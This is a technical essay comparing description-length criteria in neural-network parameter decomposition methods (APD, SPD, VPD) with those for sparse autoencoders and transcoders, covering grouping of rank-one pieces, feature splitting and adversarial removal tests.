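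On a finite dataset, two pieces that are active together on $n$ inputs and separately on one are worth merging until $\alpha$ exceeds $n \log_2 C$. Once $\alpha$ is above every such limit, each component consists of all the pieces that are active on exactly the same inputs, however many there are. SPD's 50 constant pieces in the toy model with 100 functions would still form one component of rank 50.

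Braun and colleagues accordingly describe $\alpha$ as setting the resolution of the decomposition, which is an odd role for a number introduced as the precision of an attribution. In the same network, two equally frequent pieces that coincide on 70 per cent of their inputs count as one mechanism if the attributions in the message are rounded to 8 bits, and as two if they are rounded to 16.

Whether two pieces merge also depends on the mix of data. Suppose they coincide on 95 per cent of their uses in computer code and 20 per cent of their uses in prose. At $\alpha = 8$, they stay separate if half of their uses are in code, which makes the overall figure 57.5 per cent, but merge if 60 per cent are in code, which raises it to 65 per cent.

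Neither problem is serious if the network has well-separated groups. If pieces of the same mechanism coincide on 99 per cent of their inputs and pieces of different mechanisms on 5 per cent, then every $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 495 produces the same grouping, which therefore reflects the network and its data rather than the choice of $\alpha$ within that range. If the overlaps are spread evenly between these extremes, a count of mechanisms means little unless $\alpha$ is stated, and showing how the count changes with $\alpha$ would be more informative.

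Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing $\alpha$ by working backwards from the co-activation that should be enough for a merger. For two equally frequent pieces and a dictionary of $k$ components, merging shortens the description if

$$\alpha < \frac{\mathrm{co}}{1 - \mathrm{co}} \cdot \frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

where $\mathrm{co}$ is the probability that one piece is active given that the other is. This is the rule derived above, solved for $\alpha$. With the 9,972 pieces in their language model, merging at 50 per cent requires an $\alpha$ below 6.6, and merging only above 90 per cent requires an $\alpha$ of about 60. The experimenter thus chooses the threshold directly, and $\alpha$ merely records the choice.

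### How VPD groups its pieces

SPD left the grouping of rank-one pieces implicit, while Bushnaq and colleagues give an explicit algorithm for VPD. The algorithm first turns every causal importance into a 0 or a 1, with a default cut-off of 0.01. It counts a group as active at a position in the text if any of its members is active there. This is cautious because a group's sum can be removed whenever its members can be removed in any combination, but the sum may also be removable when they can't.

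The algorithm then looks for the grouping that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of positions at which group $i$ is active and $r_i$ is the number of pieces in it. This is the APD formula added up over a batch of text, with the number of pieces standing in for rank.

Every piece starts in its own group, and each step merges two groups. With 9,972 pieces, there are almost 50 million possible first mergers. The algorithm ranks them by how much they would change the total description length and picks one at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially down the ranking. At the setting Bushnaq and colleagues use, the best merger has an 18 per cent chance of being picked, and the best five together have a 63 per cent chance. It chooses randomly because always taking the best merger can lead to a poor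 grouping that no single further merger improves.

The change in the total has three parts: shorter labels for all the other groups, fewer labels for the merged pair, and more idle rank. (The published formula for this change uses a symbol defined as the number of positions at which both groups are active. It has to mean the number at which at least one is, since otherwise pairs that never coincide would look like the best candidates, and the rule for $\alpha$ would not follow.)

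The algorithm merges groups until only one is left. It then goes back to the step after which merging began to lengthen the description, and keeps the groups from that step. The final single group is rarely a good description, because it is better than no grouping only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.28.

Unfortunately, the first of the three parts can reward merging rare pieces that have nothing to do with each other. Removing one entry from a dictionary of 9,972 shortens each label by about 0.00014 bits, which saves 0.03 bits per position when 205 pieces are active. Merging two pieces that never coincide adds 8 bits whenever either is active, so merging lowers the loss if that happens at fewer than about one position in 270. Giving more frequent pieces shorter labels would prevent this, because merging two equally rare pieces would then save one bit per use and still add 8.

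### The clusters it found

Two groups appear in a case study of how the language model closes an angle bracket. Given the text "<u,v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547, and Bushnaq and colleagues trace this prediction to 158 pieces. Three of these, one in the second attention layer and two in the third, belong to one group, whose members are active mainly on left angle brackets. All three are in value matrices, which determine what information attention copies from a position. The four members of the other group are active on left angle brackets, left curly braces, opening quotation marks and the beginnings of links.

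The first group spans two layers, as Braun and colleagues hoped parameter components would. But Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their analyses, because single pieces could usually be interpreted on their own.

They also checked whether grouping makes decompositions more reproducible. They trained VPD from different random starting points and matched each piece or group in one run with the most similar one in another. The cosine similarity between matches averaged 0.283 for single rank-one pieces and 0.318 for groups. Untrained single pieces score 0.012, but groups have no untrained baseline, so it is unclear whether the small gain comes from finding the right groups. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct set of mechanisms.

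### What the grouping misses

By their own account, Bushnaq and colleagues did not explore $\alpha$ very carefully, so the groups they report may not be the best available.

A more basic limitation is that the algorithm counts pieces as coinciding only if they are active at the same position in the text. Attention connects different positions, so the two halves of an attention mechanism may never coincide. For example, one query piece in the language model's second attention layer is important on verbs such as "is" when they follow words like "it" or "there". It works with a key piece that is important on the word "it", and together they detect phrases like "it is". Since no token is both "it" and "is", their measured co-activation should be close to zero, which gives the algorithm no basis for grouping them.

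Merging pieces that don't belong together can also lower the loss. The query and key pieces that direct attention to the previous token are active almost everywhere, so they must coincide on at least 96.5 per cent of tokens. Merging them lowers the loss at any $\alpha$ below about 360. They do belong together, but merging any other two pieces that are active almost everywhere would lower the loss just as much.

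That query piece also works with a second key piece, which helps the model attend to the last syntactic boundary. The second key piece is important on the 16 per cent of tokens that include punctuation, brackets and newlines. Each piece can belong to only one group, so a piece that several mechanisms share must be grouped with one of them or left on its own. No grouping can therefore represent both behaviours in full.

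Grouping after training also makes the removal test stricter than it needs to be. For two unlisted pieces, training tests every combination of partial removals. If the pieces belonged to one component, it would only need to test removing both by the same fraction. VPD therefore has to list two pieces whose effects cancel out, even though a single component made of both could stay off the list. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this matters much in practice. They suggest that a future method could group pieces during training, which might shorten descriptions further.

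### Is co-activation the right evidence?

Co-activation may not be a good reason to group pieces, because things can be in use at the same time without doing the same job, like the speedometer and the steering wheel in Filan's example. An obvious alternative is to group pieces by their effects. Fisher information measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter a network's output probabilities, and it can show whether changes to two pieces push the output in similar directions. K-FAC approximates Fisher information and also takes into account the activations entering each layer.

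Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, compared ten such measures of similarity, or affinities. Only the affinity used for grouping changed, not the decompositions or their losses. Mayner had predicted that Fisher would do best. The main test used 20 published decompositions of toy networks, 15 from SPD and 5 from VPD, in which the weights make clear which pieces belong to which function. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the groups are exactly right and about 0 if they are no better than chance. It also shows how well each affinity distinguishes pairs of pieces in the same mechanism from other pairs, where 0.5 is chance.

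| Affinity | Adjusted Rand index | Separation of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation, unrounded importances | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Co-activation, cut-off 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.997 |
| Co-activation, cut-off 0.01 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| K-FAC | 0.248 | 0.942 |
| Tangent-field (another gradient-based measure) | 0.211 | 0.870 |
| Fisher | −0.012 | 0.422 |
| Shuffled control | −0.001 | 0.501 |

Fisher did no better than the shuffled control. K-FAC separated pairs well, but turning the pairs into groups lost most of that information. K-FAC still reached 0.80 on the VPD decompositions. The weakest version of co-activation uses a cut-off of 0.01, the default in VPD's algorithm. Its shortfall against unrounded importances is uncertain (95 per cent interval, zero to 0.68), but the shortfall is a reason to try a higher cut-off or none.

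These networks are a favourable case for co-activation because each function has its own input and the inputs occur independently. Pieces with the same pattern of activity therefore almost always serve the same function. Mayner also fixed the number of groups at the correct value, so the experiment tests co-activation as evidence but not the description-length loss or its $\alpha$.

The order reversed on a second benchmark, which had 27 decompositions with planted groups. Fisher scored 0.36 and K-FAC 0.31, while co-activation was at chance. Mayner does not count this as a win for Fisher, because the importances that co-activation relies on carried no information about the groups. In other constructed cases, co-activation beat Fisher by 0.48. Pieces with independent triggers had the same effect on the output in those cases, so Fisher had no evidence for separating them.

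Nobody knows the true groups in the 67-million-weight language model, so Mayner tested how well the network preserves its predictions with only some groups switched on. The score is the area under a curve of prediction error over a range of total ranks, so lower is better. On held-out test text, the areas for tangent-field and K-FAC were 0.0129 and 0.0109 larger, respectively, than the area for co-activation. Both differences exceed 0.008, the average area for the three affinities on the validation text.

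Mayner also chose groups for two specific behaviours, closing brackets and predicting possessive pronouns. Removing the co-activation groups lowered the log-probability of the right token by 7 to 8 nats more than removing the rival groups did, a factor of over a thousand in probability. After "the businesswoman returned to", the co-activation groups alone restored 99.9 per cent of the lost log-probability of "her", and the other two restored essentially none. But removing the co-activation groups also harmed predictions on unrelated text more. They may contain more of the machinery that the network uses everywhere, which would make them look necessary for almost any behaviour.

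Mayner chose the number of groups by prediction error on the validation text instead of by $\alpha$. The best of the four group counts with valid results, which ranged from 512 to 4,096, was 1,024. The number of mechanisms then depends partly on the data, but it still depends on how one measures the damage, and the average used to pick 1,024 includes the two affinities that later performed worse.

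## How does a charge per mechanism differ from a charge per active feature?

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applied the minimum description length principle to sparse autoencoders three months before the APD paper appeared. Sharkey is the last author of both papers. Braun and colleagues draw the parallel that an autoencoder compresses a network's activations, while APD compresses a description of what the network does to them. The two codes have nearly the same formula, but they can rank explanations very differently by length.

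### A code for activations

Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. The message has two parts. The first, $z$, lists the active features for each input together with their strengths. The second is the decoder, the table of directions that turns such a list back into an activation vector. The description length is therefore

$$DL = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |\mathrm{Dec}|_{\text{bits}}.$$

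Only the first term grows with the number of inputs, so with enough data the decoder term becomes negligible. APD's formula leaves out the dictionary for the same reason.

The receiver recovers the activations only approximately, and Ayonrinde and colleagues do not count the bits needed to correct the error. They fix a tolerance $\varepsilon$, either for the reconstruction error or for the increase in the network's loss, and look for the autoencoder with the shortest description within that tolerance. They therefore specify in advance what the receiver must reconstruct and how precisely, which nobody has done for a list of mechanisms.

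If $L_0$ features out of $D$ are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, then

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

This is an upper bound, because a code based on how often each feature occurs can be shorter. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate it with the small language model GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 entries. They set $B$ to 7 and compare a published autoencoder with two extremes.

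| Description of one activation vector | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The activations themselves | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, which is 7 times the 1,999 bits of the index, but the formula adds the two numbers, giving 2,006. With this correction, the autoencoder still has the shortest description, but extreme sparsity comes second instead of last. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because it captures only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the other two descriptions lose nothing.

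Memorisation is a bigger threat than the table suggests, because a dictionary doesn't have to cover every possible text to do well on a particular dataset. VPD's training run had about 13 billion positions. If each had its own dictionary entry, describing a position would take only a 34-bit index, with no bits for strength. Counting the decoder rules this out, because each entry would take 5,376 bits and serve a single position. Measuring the error on new data, which Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend for small datasets, also rules it out.

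### Letting the code choose the dictionary

They tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained autoencoders with different numbers of features, typically for more than 1,000 passes through the data, and compared settings that reached the same mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. Rounding the strengths to about 5 bits changed that error by only about 0.0001. For the final description length, they used the entropy of each feature's rounded strengths, which is the average length of the best code for them.

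Small dictionaries needed many active features per image, and recording the strength of each one made the descriptions long. Their features looked like fragments of digits. Very large dictionaries needed only a few active features per image, but it took many bits to specify which ones, and the features looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose features resembled pen strokes and could appear in several different digits. Counting only active features would have favored the very large dictionaries, with their whole-digit features.

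This is encouraging, although Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by eye, and pictures of digits are much simpler than a language model's activations.

A toy example shows how the code can discourage feature splitting. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present or absent. An autoencoder can learn one direction for each and add them when both are present. Or it can learn three features that never coincide: A alone, B alone, and both together. The second dictionary always has fewer active features on average, because inputs with both A and B activate one feature instead of two.

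Suppose A and B each occur on 10 per cent of inputs, and we split them into three features: A alone, B alone, and both together. If A and B are independent, splitting lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the sum of the features' individual on-off entropies from 0.938 bits per input to 0.954. If they coincide on 5 per cent of inputs, splitting lowers that sum to 0.859 bits, so giving the combination its own entry saves bits. Splitting starts to save bits when A and B coincide on about 2.5 per cent of inputs.

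The upper bound does not capture this, because adding one entry to a dictionary of 16,384 features hardly changes the length of an index. The bound therefore depends almost entirely on the number of active features, and splitting lowers it in both cases. A description length can penalise feature splitting only if the code takes into account how often each feature is active.

### The same formula for a different item

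When every component has rank one, APD's formula for $n$ active components is $n(\log_2 C + \alpha)$. This is the autoencoder's upper bound in different notation, so it has the same limitation.

A mechanism and a feature can even be the same object. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a kind of parameter decomposition if one drops the requirement that the pieces sum to the weights. Each transcoder feature takes the dot product of the activations $a$ with an encoder direction $v$ and, if the result is positive, adds that multiple of a decoder direction $u$ to the output. An active feature therefore contributes $u\,(v \cdot a)$, as a rank-one piece of a matrix does.

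The two codes differ, however, in what they count as active. A transcoder feature is active if its activation passes a threshold, which can be checked at that layer, whereas a parameter component is active if the network's output depends on it, which also involves all the later computation. Braun and colleagues point out that both rules filter out the small overlaps caused by superposition, one with a threshold and the other with attributions. But a feature that the network represents and never uses takes up bits only in the transcoder code.

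The number that accompanies each item also has a clearer purpose in the code for activations. Without the strengths, the friend can't rebuild the activation vector, while it was hard to say what Alice would do with her attributions. (As with Alice, the code makes sense only if the friend can't simply compute the activations by running the network on the text.)

The constraints also differ. An autoencoder or transcoder can add any features as long as the error stays small, whereas a parameter decomposition has to divide up a fixed set of weights, and any mechanism it leaves off the list must be removable.

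### A layer that applies a linear map

Braun and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why the difference matters. Suppose a layer of a language model just multiplies its input by a matrix. A transcoder can keep improving its sparsity and reconstruction by describing that layer with more features, each active on fewer inputs. A parameter decomposition should instead find a single component that performs the linear map, since the layer does only one thing.

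Their argument has no numbers, but we can calculate them with the bit formula. We assume the layer has 512 dimensions, each number takes 8 bits, and the dictionary has 16,384 entries, so an index takes 14 bits.

| Description of one input | Index bits | State bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component of rank 512 | 14 | 4,096 | 4,110 |
| The same matrix as 512 rank-one pieces | 7,168 | 4,096 | 11,264 |
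| 32 transcoder features | 448 | 256 | 704, plus the error |

By this count the transcoder has a far shorter description, because only 14 of the component's 4,110 bits name the mechanism. The other 4,096 encode 512 activations at 8 bits each, so the component's description is in effect a dense code for the activations plus a label.

The single component would give the shorter exact description only if correcting the transcoder's error took more than 3,406 bits. If the transcoder captures 93 per cent of the variance, like the GPT-2 autoencoder, and all 512 coordinates follow normal distributions with equal variance and equal error, then it saves about 1.9 bits per coordinate. Correcting the output to the original precision then takes about 3,110 more bits, for a total of roughly 3,820, a little less than the single component's 4,110. Real activations don't have equal variance in all directions,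 so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows that even an exact description need not be shorter with the single component.

Counting the dictionary makes the transcoder's total description longer only on small datasets. The transcoder stores 16.8 million numbers, 64 times as many as the matrix's 262,144 weights. At 8 bits each, the difference is about 132 million bits. If the transcoder saves 3,406 bits per input, it makes up the difference after about 39,000 inputs, or fewer than 80 passages of 512 tokens.

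There is also no obvious place to stop enlarging the dictionary. Doubling its size adds one bit to each index, so the description gets shorter once doubling cuts the number of active features from 32 to 30.

The comparison depends on $\alpha$, and the single component has the shorter description when $\alpha$ is below about 0.9 bits per number. Its description is also much shorter, at 22 bits, if a component needs only one attribution whatever its rank, as Semendinger suggested. But under that rule the undivided network has the shortest description of all, so there is no reason to decompose it. Under the version of the formula that does provide a reason, the transcoder has the shorter description here.

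Braun and colleagues also object that the transcoder's short list leaves out the connections between features. With 16,384 features on each side of the layer, a table of how each input feature affects each output feature could have 268 million entries, about a thousand times the number of weights in the matrix. Much of that table would be redundant, and it would grow with the dictionaries even though the layer stayed the same.

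### What prevents a mechanism from splitting

So description length alone doesn't rule out splitting. Braun and colleagues say faithfulness does, because adding more components "would prevent the components from summing up to the original network weights".

The identity, the simplest linear map, shows the size of this effect. If a piece reads and writes along the same unit vector $v$, its matrix is $vv^\top$, whose diagonal entries sum to 1. For a dictionary of 16,384 such pieces, the diagonals sum to 16,384, which is 32 times the 512 of the 512-dimensional identity. (The example also has 32 active features, but this is a coincidence.) For the pieces to sum to the identity, they must shrink to a thirty-second of their size on average. But then 32 of them can't reproduce an activation vector. If they are at right angles to each other and the vector lies in their span, they return about 3 per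 cent of it.

This prevents a parameter decomposition from copying the transcoder. It means small pieces can't work alone, so splitting no longer shortens the list. It doesn't directly limit the number of pieces, because 16,384 small ones can add up to the identity.

However, the sum requirement alone doesn't prevent splitting, because one extra component can absorb the excess and restore the sum. VPD has such a leftover component for every matrix, so the sum is exact whatever the other pieces are. In their paper on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore give a different main reason why mechanisms don't split, which is that the unlisted pieces have to be removable in any combination, not only all at once.

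They describe a mechanism that needs two pieces, and suppose that training replaces these with many specialised pieces in the same plane, only one of which is listed at a time. If there are 20 of them, with directions spread evenly around the plane and each strong enough to do the job alone, then on an input along one of these directions the listed piece gives the right output $a$. The other 19 would add $9a$ at full strength. Random removal leaves them at half strength on average, so they add $4.5a$, and the average output is 5.5 times the correct size. In any single draw, the output will usually also point in the wrong direction. Training can reduce this error only by giving up the specialised pieces or by listing more of them.

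A transcoder never faces this test, because its inactive features contribute exactly nothing.

### Testing for splitting in trained networks

In their paper on SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues built the linear-map case into a network that they already understood. They took the toy model of superposition and inserted an identity matrix $I$ in the middle:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\, W x + b).$$

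In the smaller version, five features share two dimensions at that point. When only one feature is present, the hidden vector points in one of five directions, so $I$ could be split into five specialised pieces with only one active on each of these inputs. An ordinary decomposition of $I$ needs just two pieces, but both are active on almost every input. A charge that counted only active pieces would therefore be lower for the five specialised pieces.

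SPD used two of the 20 pieces available for the matrix, and the other 18 had negligible weights. In the larger version, with 40 features in ten dimensions, it used ten. Both counts are the smallest possible, since a matrix of rank $r$ can't be a sum of fewer than $r$ outer products. SPD also recovered the columns of $W$, with cosine similarities of 1.000 and lengths within about 3 per cent. APD failed on this model.

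The model is very small, and protection from splitting also depends on the training settings. In the model with 100 functions, SPD found the right 50 pieces for the second matrix when the penalty was well chosen, but about 100 when it was too high.

The test on a language model is more demanding. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD four times on their 67-million-weight network, with half, one, two and four times as many pieces as in their main decomposition (about 19,500 to 156,000). They counted the pieces that were active at least once per million tokens. For comparison, they trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features, also an eightfold range.

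The transcoders used nearly all their features at both sizes, while VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces in all four runs. VPD's sparsity and reconstruction error also stayed about the same, so neither improved by making the other worse. VPD's penalty on frequent use rewards finer pieces, which makes the result more impressive.

(The main decomposition had 9,972 pieces in use by a similar criterion, so the four runs probably differ from it in some way other than capacity. That doesn't affect the comparison among them.)

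Another possible explanation for a flat count is that training can't bring spare pieces into use even when they would lower the loss. Starting a run from a deliberately split decomposition and watching whether the fragments merge would help distinguish the two explanations. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

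A larger dictionary might simply find more things, so they also checked whether the transcoders' additional features were fragments of old ones. They compared the directions in which features write and counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0 per cent of features had more than one match in the larger one. The same comparison between VPD's smallest and largest runs gave 2.7 per cent.

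The first number is good evidence that transcoders split features. The second is weaker than it looks, because VPD's pieces often lack even one match. Between runs that differ only in their random starting point, a VPD piece and its best match have an average similarity of 0.48 in output direction, which is below the cut-off. For transcoders trained in the usual way to reproduce each layer's activations, the average is 0.81. A method whose pieces vary this much from run to run will rarely produce double matches, whether or not it splits features. The instability may come from training on the network's final output, since per-layer transcoders trained that way reach only 0.44. The flat count doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence.

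### The case for features

A single component describes well what the linear layer does, but not what passes through it. For someone who wants to know whether the network is representing a name, a date or a line of code at that point, 32 named features are more useful than one mechanism that is active on every input and has 512 coordinates with no individual meaning. Braun and colleagues recognise this difference and describe components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm", not as representations of the input.

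They suggest that features might nevertheless be properly defined as the properties of an input that activate particular mechanisms. This would explain why "cat" can be a feature while "cat or car" normally isn't, since few networks have a mechanism dedicated to that combination. In the linear layer, though, every input activates the same mechanism, so this definition identifies no features there. Features would have to be defined by the mechanisms of other layers.

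Codes for features are also easier to compare. At a fixed tolerance, description length can rank dictionaries of any size or kind by how few bits they need to transmit the same activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of "animal" and "bird". An ordinary autoencoder might learn one feature for birds and another for all other animals, and the two are never active together. A hierarchical code first encodes whether there is an animal, then encodes whether it is a bird only if there is one. If a fifth of inputs contain an animal and half of those are birds, the ordinary code takes 0.938 bits per input and the hierarchical one takes 0.922, even though more of its features are active on average.

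They also require independent additivity, a condition that can't be expressed in bits. It says that the explanation of several active features together should be the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, a dictionary of 25,000 features would leave over 300 million pairs to study. An autoencoder with a linear decoder meets the condition because each feature adds its own vector to the reconstruction. Parameter components also add up in weight space, but their effects on the output may not, because those effects pass through nonlinear functions.

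Experiments on larger models give features some further support. Cao and colleagues decomposed single weight matrices, which are linear maps. In GPT-2, they split a matrix of rank at most 768 into 24,576 pieces, about 32 of which were active at a time. On the odd-one-out test, where guessing gives 20 per cent, they obtained these scores.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
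| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder treated as a parameter decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Their own method, which ties pieces to features | 68% | 62% | 57% |

They also removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature and measured how selectively this changed the feature. In Qwen-3-8B, removing pieces from their own method was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones. The factor was 2.5 for the transcoder and 0.9 for VPD, which is no better than random. When they also trained the transcoder with VPD's faithfulness and removal losses, its results generally got worse. The constraints that prevent splitting may make pieces harder to interpret.

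The editing test favors methods built around features, because it uses a separate sparse autoencoder to define its targets. VPD also did better on the network it was developed for. When Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's pieces scored about as well in the odd-one-out test as the features of ordinary transcoders.

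## What stops a short but false list of mechanisms?

The removal test may make the pieces of a decomposition harder to interpret, but without it the shortest list can describe something other than the network. Braun and colleagues show this with a counterexample. Take a network that can do several tasks, and train a separate expert network of the same shape for each task, without looking at how the original does it. Let the experts' weights be the components $P_1, \dots, P_{C-1}$, and let one last component absorb the difference:

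$$P_C = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c .$$

The components now sum exactly to the original weights. On any input, the expert for that task produces the right output by itself, so the list contains only that expert and never the last component. But the experts may have nothing in common with the original network's mechanisms.

In their paper on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues make up a separate low-rank component for every data point. These components form a lookup table of the training data, which can be built without looking inside the network. In their language model, a component with a total rank of two could produce almost any chosen prediction at one position. One rank-one piece makes a neuron respond to the current token, and the other makes that neuron write the vector that leads to the prediction. With one entry per training position, the list takes 50 bits (34 for the index and 16 for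 the state), compared with about 4,360 for VPD's real list.

Including the dictionary in the description length would rule out the lookup table, as it does for memorised activations, but not the experts. Ten experts and a leftover component contain about 310 million numbers for the matrices that VPD decomposes. At 16 bits each, these numbers add less than half a bit per position when spread over VPD's training run.

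### Removing the parts separately

Requiring that components be removable in any combination excludes both constructions, and a very small network can show why. The network doubles its input by adding the contributions of two routes, the first with a weight of 2 and the second with a weight of 0. A false decomposition has one expert for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Both experts double the input through the second route, which the network doesn't use. The leftover component then needs weights of 2 and −4.

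For a positive input $x$, the list contains only the first expert. The output depends on which of the other two parts stay in.

| Unlisted parts that stay in | Weight on first route | Weight on second route | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0 | $2x$ |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | $2x$ |
| Only the second expert | 0 | 4 | $4x$ |
| Only the leftover | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The list passes if we remove both unlisted parts at once or scale both down by the same fraction, because their errors cancel. It fails only when we scale the two by different amounts. To pass the full test, the list has to include all three parts. The true decomposition is a single part with weights of 2 and 0, so it needs only one entry, and minimality favours it.

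APD only estimates the result of this test with gradients, which don't help here because all three parts have the same attribution, $2|x|$. VPD fixes the importance of every leftover component at zero, so training always tests whether the network works without it.

Bushnaq and colleagues give another reason for the strict test, which is that it lets people combine explanations of different inputs. If one list explains the first input and another explains the second, a network built from the parts on both lists should still give the right output on both inputs. In the example, the lists for positive and negative inputs contain one expert each, and a network with both experts returns $4x$.

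### One matrix or a hundred parts?

In the toy model with 100 functions and 50 neurons, APD splits the output matrix, which leads out of the neurons, into about 100 parts, one per function. SPD instead produces 50 constant pieces that together amount to a single component of rank 50.

For an input with one non-zero feature, a dictionary of 100 entries and $\alpha = 8$ bits, APD's answer for this matrix takes $\log_2 100 + 8 \approx 15$ bits and SPD's takes $\log_2 100 + 50 \times 8 \approx 407$. APD's answer is shorter for such an input at any positive $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 8$, it stays shorter until 28 features are non-zero at once, and the average input has one.

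So the answer that Bushnaq and colleagues reject in the SPD paper takes fewer bits. They had considered both answers possible beforehand. Their main evidence is that a single input feature makes many pieces of the output matrix causally important, and they attribute APD's answer to a poor choice of $k$. They also cite SPD's closer match with how the network uses its neurons. But they measure that match by splitting only the matrix that feeds the neurons and keeping the output matrix whole, so the result can't settle how to divide the output matrix.

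The two-layer version of the model is better evidence, because SPD again finds one component of rank 50, now spread over both output matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues also report in the VPD paper that the splitting that SPD produced at high penalties largely disappears without negative masks.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect SPD's answer. The output matrix takes only 50 activations as input, so what it does spans at most 50 dimensions. If 100 rank-one parts each reproduced the matrix's entire response to one function, each would account for one full dimension, making 100 in total. Parts that sum to the matrix and each write in the right direction can therefore supply, on average, only half of the response to their own function. The unlisted parts have to supply the rest.

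A split into 100 parts, each writing to only one output, can still get each function's main output right while leaving out its side effects on the other 99. These side effects can't all be small, because 50 activations can't control 100 outputs independently. If all the main effects are equally strong, the squares of a function's side effects sum, on average, to at least the square of its main effect. Spread evenly, that is about a tenth of the main effect on each of the other outputs.

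Whether the unlisted parts can be removed therefore depends on whether errors of that size matter. They usually didn't matter in the random removals that Braun and colleagues tried. APD's answer can pass a tolerant test, but a strict test requires the whole matrix. The bit formula can't be used to choose between the tests, because it has no term for the error.

### Why random removal misses the worst cases

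SPD scales down unlisted pieces by random amounts, which rarely produces the most damaging combination. Suppose ten unlisted pieces can substitute for one another, and the output fails only if all ten fall below a tenth of their strength. Independent random draws produce that combination once in 10 billion attempts. VPD's training run covers about 13 billion positions, so random removal would reveal the problem roughly once, while the penalty on importance would keep all ten pieces off the list at every position.

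Bushnaq and colleagues found that random removal misses such cases in practice. When they trained without an adversary, some permitted removals made the network's output worse than random.

VPD's adversary is an optimiser that searches for such removals. It runs the network with the unlisted pieces set to some strengths, measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output, and uses the gradient to adjust each strength to increase the divergence. If a strength leaves its permitted range, the adversary moves it back to the nearest limit. The adversary can't change a piece with an importance of 1, because that piece's permitted range is a single point, but it can change the leftover components.

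Starting this search from scratch at every training step would take too much computing power. The training adversary therefore makes only three adjustments per step and carries its settings over to the next batch of text. VPD also keeps SPD's random removals, with equal weight, because they prevent training from stalling early and from neglecting average removals.

A training adversary that keeps its settings could get stuck and stop finding weaknesses. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start a new search on 128 passages of 512 tokens and run it for longer.

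| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original network |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |
| No search, all weight matrices set to zero | 67.2 |

For comparison, giving all 50,277 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$. After 160 steps, the adversary has made the network's predictions worse than uniform guessing, although it has changed only pieces that were supposed to be unimportant. After 20 steps, the damage is much smaller, and the network's text still isn't complete nonsense.

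The adversary also affects how long a list has to be. Given "The princess lost", the language model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and searched for short lists that preserve this prediction. In the first search, the listed pieces only had to work alone. In the second, they also had to work under random and adversarial removals of the rest. The table gives the probability of "her" with each list, using four steps of adversarial search in the last column.

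| Length of list | Listed pieces alone | Others removed at random | Others removed by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

At 21.3 bits per entry, the six-piece list takes about 128 bits and the longer one about 3,200. Without the adversary, the short list appears to work very well, and it even predicts "her" more confidently than the full network does. That extra confidence is a warning sign, because the six pieces are enough to promote "her" but the list leaves out the pieces that hold back competing predictions. The adversary can remove those omitted pieces.

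A search that used random removal without an adversary produced a list of 14 pieces, and the probability still fell below 0.0005 under attack. Even the list of 150 isn't quite complete, since the adversary lowers the probability below the network's own 0.586.

### When the adversary is too strict

But demanding full robustness would reject lists that most people would accept. In a network with superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little interference to the output. These contributions mostly cancel, but an adversary can remove all those that push the output down and keep those that push it up.

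At a typical position in the language model, about 9,767 of the pieces used elsewhere are off the list. Suppose each shifts the same output by 0.001, half up and half down, so that they cancel in the intact network. Scaling each piece by an independent random amount typically shifts the output by about 0.03. Removing every piece that pushes down shifts it by almost 4.9, about 170 times as much. Full robustness would therefore require long lists of pieces that individually have almost no effect.

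Bushnaq and colleagues want the adversary to find systematic faults, where one choice of removals does damage on many inputs. For evaluation, they therefore make it use a single setting per piece across the whole batch. Interference has different signs on different inputs, so a setting that exploits it at one position should do little at another. The adversary also has fewer settings, one for each of the 38,912 pieces and 24 leftover components, than the 65,536 positions it attacks. This makes it hard to attribute the divergence of 40.2 to interference alone.

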